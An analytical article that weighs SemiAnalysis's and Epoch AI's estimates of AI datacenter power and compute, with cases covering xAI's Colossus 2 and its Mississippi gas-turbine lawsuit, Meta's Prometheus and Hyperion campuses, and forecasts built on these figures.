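Cooling counts can also reveal exaggerated claims about capacity. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch's researchers found only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch's site history puts the computing equipment at 239 MW that month.

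### Gas turbines across the state line

The missing power equipment was just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant there in mid-2025, and pictures showed power lines and Tesla batteries linking it to Colossus 2. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted seven 35 MW turbines in operation, and about 460 MW running or under construction.

SemiAnalysis cited a forecast by Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines, of more than 1.1 GW in operation across both Memphis sites by the second quarter of 2027. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book, or 1,140 MW. About 240 MW of this was at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between Solaris and xAI would own the other 900 MW. SemiAnalysis predicted that xAI would also take most of the 425 MW that Solaris had not yet contracted, bringing the total above 1.5 GW.

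Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines at Southaven in February 2026, with about 495 MW of capacity, and 69 in July, with more than 1.2 GW. Court filings put the number at 57 in June, according to a Mississippi Today report that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) cites. Southaven alone had passed Solaris's total for both sites almost a year early, although some of the turbines may have come from other suppliers.

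### The dispute over permits and pollution

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called xAI's move to Mississippi after opposition in Tennessee a "genius move". They said regulators had let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, but the free part of the article did not discuss air pollution or whether the exemption was lawful.

The exemption is now at issue in a federal lawsuit, which Stan (2026) describes in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It says that xAI broke the Clean Air Act by installing turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that there were at least 27 by April. It estimates that each year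 they could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

*Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, which is helping to represent the NAACP, also lists potential emissions of up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde from the plant, half a mile from homes. These are the plaintiffs' figures, not measurements. The regulator issued a permit on 10 March 2026, when xAI was planning 41 turbines, according to an NAACP press release (2026). The plaintiffs still claim in the lawsuit that the 27 turbines are unpermitted.

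xAI replied that the turbines are temporary mobile units and that it had relied on the regulator's view. It also argued that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports two further arguments: the NAACP cannot sue on behalf of its members, and enforcing air standards is primarily the states' job. The Justice Department backed xAI on national security grounds, since the US military uses xAI's model, Grok.

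Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but refused to let it end the lawsuit, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan reports that she found that the plant is not an exempt "mobile source" and that the regulator's opinion does not bind the court. She has not yet ruled on whether xAI is liable.

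The case could also affect the capacity estimates, because the chips at Colossus 2 depend on the plant's power. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* reports that the NAACP has asked for an order to shut the plant down. SpaceX told investors that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

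### When Colossus 2 became the largest site

In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that xAI's capacity for a single training cluster would pass Meta's and Anthropic's by the third quarter of that year. They expected Colossus 2 to become "the largest single datacenter in the world" and its chips to be training large models early in 2026, if xAI could raise the money to buy them.

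Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2, set beside those in its June 2026 list of record holders, show it behind its rivals until the middle of that year. The figures are in H100 equivalents:

| Date | Colossus 2 | Largest other site |
|---|---:|---|
| September 2025 | 0 | 300,000 (Amazon for Anthropic, Indiana) |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 370,000 (Microsoft, Atlanta) |
| January 2026 | 278,000 | 470,000 (Amazon for Anthropic, Indiana) |
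| April 2026 | 556,000 | 690,000 (Amazon for Anthropic, Indiana) |
| Late June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 820,000 (Amazon for Anthropic, Indiana) |

So Colossus 2 took the lead about nine months after the forecast quarter, partly because SemiAnalysis forecast when the building would be ready for chips, while Epoch counts computing that can run. But even the building had only about 200 MW of cooling in September 2025, less than the power of Colossus 1. Together, the two sites would have put xAI ahead in October 2025, with roughly 490,000 H100 equivalents, but they were not a single datacenter.

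The forecast looks better over a longer period. Epoch AI's latest ranking puts Colossus 2 first in both computing and power, with 1,246 MW. But the site may not have been the "First Gigawatt Datacenter" of the article's title. In the previous version of the ranking, Amazon's site was already above 1 GW and Colossus 2 had 946 MW.

The analysts also listed ways for xAI to find enough floor space for a gigawatt, such as adding a second storey or buying land near the power plant. xAI has since acquired an 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven, according to Cleanview. The analysts had less information about xAI's finances, writing only that they had "heard of" a fundraising round as large as $40 billion.

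The size of Colossus 2 also does not show how much computing xAI has for its own models. Epoch lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside xAI, with Anthropic's use starting in June 2026.

### Meta's tents and the Prometheus cluster

xAI's speed also influenced Meta, according to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*. In 2024 Meta had dropped the H-shaped building it had used for a decade and adopted a design meant for AI. A year later it began putting GPU clusters in tents.

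SemiAnalysis based its description of the tents on pictures from early July 2025, which show light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup diesel generators. Generators sit outdoors, so their absence from the pictures is fairly good evidence that there were none. SemiAnalysis had less support for its suggestion that Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days.

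Meta has confirmed the basic design. It calls the tents "rapid deployment structures", according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. Data Centre Magazine (2026) also reports that they have no diesel backup. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records batteries near one group by March 2026, so the tents there may have some protection against short power cuts.

The tents belong to Prometheus, a 1 GW training cluster spread across New Albany, Ohio. The name came from unnamed people in Meta's infrastructure organisation, and Meta now uses it publicly. Patel and colleagues could map the buildings from above, but they said only that they believed a network linked them. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* later described a network joining Meta's halls and tents to rented capacity nearby, much as Patel and colleagues had expected.

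SemiAnalysis also reported that Meta was building two 200 MW gas plants with the energy company Williams because the local grid could not keep up. It listed the first plant's 15 turbines and 15 gas engines by model. Both plants are real, but they came later than the tents. According to Epoch, the first five tents in the northern group had roofs by January 2026. At the end of August, their power plant was still not ready.

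Infrared video showed which tents elsewhere on the site were running. On 31 August, the roof vents of four tents in a group of six were warm. Turbines with 69% of the nearby gas plant's capacity were operating, which fits four tents out of six. Without this kind of evidence, it is easy to mistake a finished tent for a working one. In June, Epoch listed Prometheus at 680,000 H100 equivalents for 18 May, but its October page gives 419,000 for the same date.

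Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that Prometheus would come online in 2026, and part of it has. Epoch estimates that it had 471 MW of IT power at the end of August. Epoch's latest ranking lists 676 MW, the figure it had projected for 30 November, so this may not be a new observation. Epoch expects Prometheus to pass 1 GW of IT power only in the third quarter of 2028, when a third gas plant is due. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% at the sites Epoch tracks, so Prometheus's total power capacity could already be between about 810 MW and 1 GW.

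### Hyperion

The name of Meta's second large cluster, Hyperion, also came from unnamed sources. Patel and colleagues had a picture from 1 July 2025 showing construction in Louisiana, where Meta had broken ground at the end of 2024. They used the firm's own models to forecast that the first phase would have more than 1.5 GW of IT power and make Hyperion the world's largest individual campus by the end of 2027.

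The forecast now looks at least a year too early. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* counted no computing in operation in late November 2026. It projects 1,117 MW for the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later. Epoch had also expected faster progress. Its June 2026 list projected that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, but it now expects 2.8 million at the end of 2028.

Construction at Meta's Hyperion campus is well ahead of the power supply. Satellite images from September 2026 show three of the nine buildings complete, with their cooling nearly installed. But Entergy, the local utility, expects the two gas plants beside the campus to be running only by the end of 2028, and Epoch bases its date for Hyperion on that estimate. If Meta finds temporary power, as xAI did in Southaven, some of Hyperion could start sooner.

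## Who has relied on the estimates, and how well have they held up?

Some forecasters and policy analysts have drawn on SemiAnalysis's estimates in their published work. The firm's clients rarely say how they have used its numbers.

### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, on whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. Its researchers looked at power, chips, data and delays within a training run, and expected power to run short first. They estimated how much power one developer could gather across several US sites by 2030:

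| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US datacenter capacity in 2024 | 40 GW | Epoch, with SemiAnalysis data as a check |
| Capacity in 2030 | 90 GW | Epoch's choice of 15% growth a year |
| Non-AI capacity in 2024 | 37 GW | 40 GW minus 3 GW for AI, from SemiAnalysis data |
| Non-AI capacity in 2030 | 60 GW | 8% growth a year, SemiAnalysis's forecast |
| Left for AI in 2030 | 30 GW | 90 GW minus 60 GW |
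| Largest company's share | 33% | Epoch, from chip holdings |
| Part of that share in one training run | 80% | Epoch's assumption |
| Largest training run | 8 GW | 30 GW × 33% × 80% |

Epoch derived the SemiAnalysis gigawatt figures from a chart of the firm's data. It read North American critical IT power at the end of 2023 as 22,109 MW for non-AI and 2,537 MW for AI, then multiplied these by PUEs of 1.5 and 1.2 to get 33 GW and 3 GW, or about 36 GW in total. The same conversion gave 48 GW for the end of 2024.

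Epoch used these totals only to support a figure it had reached another way. US datacenters drew a little over 20 GW on average, and Epoch's sources suggested that they used 40 to 60% of their capacity, which implies 33 to 50 GW. The 48 GW total now looks doubtful, but Epoch's figure doesn't depend on it. Adding 12 GW in a year would have meant 8 to 10 GW of new critical IT power in North America alone. The firm's own world totals for 2023 and 2024 are almost equal, which leaves no room for that much growth, though the counts may not cover the same sites.

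SemiAnalysis's most influential number was the 8% growth rate for non-AI datacenters, which Epoch attributes to the firm in a footnote. The firm's data showed recent growth of 11 to 13%, and Goldman Sachs expected 10.7%. At Goldman's rate, non-AI uses would take 68 GW by 2030, leaving 22 GW for AI. The largest training run could then get slightly less than 6 GW, and Epoch thought a run that kept to the trend would need about 6 GW. Whether Epoch's central case leaves any spare power therefore depends on the growth rate assumed for non-AI datacenters.

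Epoch's own 15% growth rate mattered even more. In SemiAnalysis's data, total capacity grew by about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and developers planned growth of 32% a year for 2024 and 2025. Six years of 20% growth would bring the total to 119 GW and double AI's portion to nearly 60 GW. Errors like these multiply, which is why Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 GW for the largest training run, with 80% confidence.

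A year later, Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, projected more than 50 GW for US AI by 2030. They started from 5 GW in 2025, half of an assumed world total of 10 GW, and tried several growth rates. The trend in installed Nvidia chips gave 60 GW, continued growth in hyperscalers' capex gave 50 GW, and a cautious capex forecast from Bloomberg Intelligence gave 30 GW. Epoch and EPRI cited SemiAnalysis for details such as the PUE of AI sites and the efficiency of Nvidia's B200 chip, but did not use its capacity data to calculate the total.

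The increase from 30 GW to more than 50 GW is only partly a revision, because Epoch AI estimated different things in the two years. In 2024 it estimated how much power other users would leave for AI. In 2025 it extrapolated AI's demand and warned that it had not modelled in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

Even so, the 2024 central case was probably too low. It implied about 9.5 GW of US AI capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch's current estimates for twelve campuses (Google's seven in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio, plus Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus, Microsoft's Atlanta site and Amazon's in Indiana) already add up to about 6 GW, and the US has many more campuses.

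### Two other published uses

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited SemiAnalysis in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others had estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Aschenbrenner converted this to roughly 10,000 H100s, multiplied by ten every two years, and projected a cluster of 100 million H100 equivalents drawing 100 GW around 2030. That would take more than a fifth of US electricity production. He also quoted SemiAnalysis's figure of about 1,400 W per H100, but used 1,000 W for simplicity.

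Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster of about 1 million H100 equivalents and 1 GW for 2026. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 in late June 2026 is 1.1 million H100 equivalents, so he was very nearly right. SemiAnalysis deserves only a little of the credit, because the forecast depended mostly on the growth rate. If the figure for GPT-4 had been wrong by a factor of two, each milestone would have moved by only about seven months.

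*The AI Power Surge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, depends more directly on the paid data. It models how investment, chips and power rise together nationally, and calibrates the model with site-level data from SemiAnalysis. In its most aggressive scenario, US generative AI needs about 84 GW by 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024. That figure is so high mainly because the scenario assumes that the investment surge after ChatGPT lasts for eight years or more. Readers without the data cannot repeat the calibration or tell how much it changed the result. OpenAI, which stands to gain from a faster build-out of power, funded the work.

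### Checking a dataset that few people can see

A fair test of SemiAnalysis would compare all its forecasts for a given date, including those it later changed, with what companies built. Clients who kept their old quarterly workbooks could do this. Outsiders have only the scattered figures the firm chose to release, sometimes after events had proved it right. For example, it published its account of Microsoft's pause about four months after it says it told clients.

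The firm's clients also include companies it measures. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these companies and large investors rely on the datacenter model for billion-dollar investment decisions.

Clients who trade on SemiAnalysis's estimates lose money if they are wrong, so the firm has a strong reason to be accurate. But its business also rewards surprising claims and sounding sure of them. It needs the goodwill of some companies it covers, both for sales and for access such as Patel's tour of Microsoft's Atlanta site. Investors who get a note early can trade before the public learns of it. These are good reasons to put more weight on estimates supported by a picture or public document, though they don't show that the firm has distorted any of its estimates.

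### A public alternative

Epoch AI opened a free database of large AI sites in November 2025. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 15% of what chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier dataset of more than 500 systems from public data, captured only 10 to 20% of capacity, so images and permits seem to have helped a great deal.

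Epoch still covers far fewer sites than SemiAnalysis, whose model includes 6,000 facilities. It prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But anyone can read its method and see the evidence for each site.

Epoch's researchers find sites through news, other databases and satellite images. They recognised Amazon buildings in Mississippi, for instance, because they resembled ones in Indiana. They then estimate power from the cooling equipment. From the specifications of hundreds of products, they worked out how cooling capacity varies with the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit:

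IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The overhead term accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also produce. At Google's Omaha site, the estimate was 210.5 MW of cooling, based on seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

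If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment. It trusts this method more, but companies seldom disclose the chip count. For Abilene, Epoch had six sources with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half the cooling method's estimate. In practice, Epoch's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other reference values, but Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of those values, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Epoch's worst published error was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, about four times its current estimate.

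Epoch's forecasts have also been too early. In November 2025, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026 and Meta's Prometheus to do so in May. Both sites missed those dates by months.

### Why the two can rank sites differently

SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt datacenter in a September 2025 headline. Two months later, Epoch expected Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass 1 GW first, in January 2026. Outsiders can't see where SemiAnalysis's paid model ranks New Carlisle, but several differences in how the two organisations count could produce different rankings even from the same evidence.

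SemiAnalysis normally counts critical IT power, while Epoch's November forecast was for total power, which a less efficient site can reach with less IT power. At Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, New Carlisle would need 833 MW of critical IT power to reach 1 GW of total power. Colossus 2 would need only 714 MW at the default of 1.4 for companies that are not hyperscalers.

Ranking the sites by computing capacity changes the order again. Epoch expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to reach a gigawatt first but xAI's Colossus 2 to have the most computing capacity in 2026, because New Carlisle relies on Amazon's Trainium chips and Colossus 2 on Nvidia's. Epoch's later estimates support both forecasts.

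Amazon's buildings are also hard to measure. Its standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover it. Analysts have to rely more on permits and chip counts, which leaves more room for them to disagree.

Epoch partly based its default PUE of 1.4 on a figure that SemiAnalysis published, so where their estimates agree, Epoch's may not be fully independent.

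### What satellite images can establish

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An analyst can't easily tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use.

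The Federation's analysis, written by someone who had worked on Epoch's database, accepts that nobody can see GPUs from above, but argues that images can verify construction and give a broad idea of capacity. For example, Khazna, the developer of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

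The Federation's example gives Heim and Pilz some support on capacity. Epoch's cooling model put Colossus 1 at 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published 300 MW, but it is too wide to show whether a company has exaggerated its capacity by half. The substations gave a better estimate. Memphis's utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one, and the author inferred the same for another of similar size. The utility's later statements supported that inference.

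Images also show construction better than operation. To track operation, SemiAnalysis uses its estimates of chip shipments, which are harder for an outsider to check than a count of chillers.

### The 2026 dispute over delays

In April 2026 Bloomberg published an estimate by Sightline Climate, a research firm, that about 12 GW of datacenters were due to open in the United States that year but only 5 GW were under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's capacity faced delay or cancellation.

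Knuhtsen and colleagues answered in June that, over six months, their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for hyperscalers' self-built sites and less than 5% for colocation. They also said that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

Their main argument was that most cancelled projects had existed only on paper. Energy Abundance had announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site. Some trackers listed all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst, a Texas project, for 2026, though its developer had planned only 50 MW by then. The Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considered 311 GW of datacenter demand there to be "phantom".

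This argument is convincing about the cancelled projects, since a site with no permits or equipment was never going to open within months. It does not establish SemiAnalysis's own total, because the comparison with Sightline rests on SemiAnalysis's unpublished counts, and Knuhtsen and colleagues were guessing at which projects Sightline tracks.

The small revisions are weak evidence too. If one 500 MW site slips into 2027 and another moves forward into 2026, the total stays the same even though the forecast was wrong about both. If the analysts assume too much power for a standard building, that error will carry through every update without causing a revision. Six months is also a short time, and most buildings due by December 2026 were probably under construction a year earlier, so the forecast should have been steady. One third party reports that the firm cut its AI power outlook by a third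 in November 2026. If so, its longer forecasts have moved much more.

Individual sites provide better evidence. Core Scientific, a datacenter developer, had told investors that it would deliver 250 MW to the neocloud CoreWeave by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis published an image from 29 October of Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, which shows several buildings without chillers, and says it promptly warned clients of delays. The image supports the warning, but the evidence for when clients were warned is the firm's own statement.

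Where outcomes are public, SemiAnalysis has been better at measuring what exists than at predicting when the largest campuses will be ready. Its chip count for Colossus 2 held up, but the dates it forecast for Colossus 2 to take the lead, Google to have a gigawatt for AI in Ohio and Meta to open Hyperion all look too early. The firm criticises others for trusting optimistic schedules, but its own forecasts for these campuses were also too optimistic.

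Knuhtsen and colleagues also count CoreWeave as a success, because their prediction that it would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026 was "exactly the Company's guide". That guidance is also a forecast, so the match shows only that SemiAnalysis and CoreWeave expected the same thing. CoreWeave's year-end results should show whether both were right.
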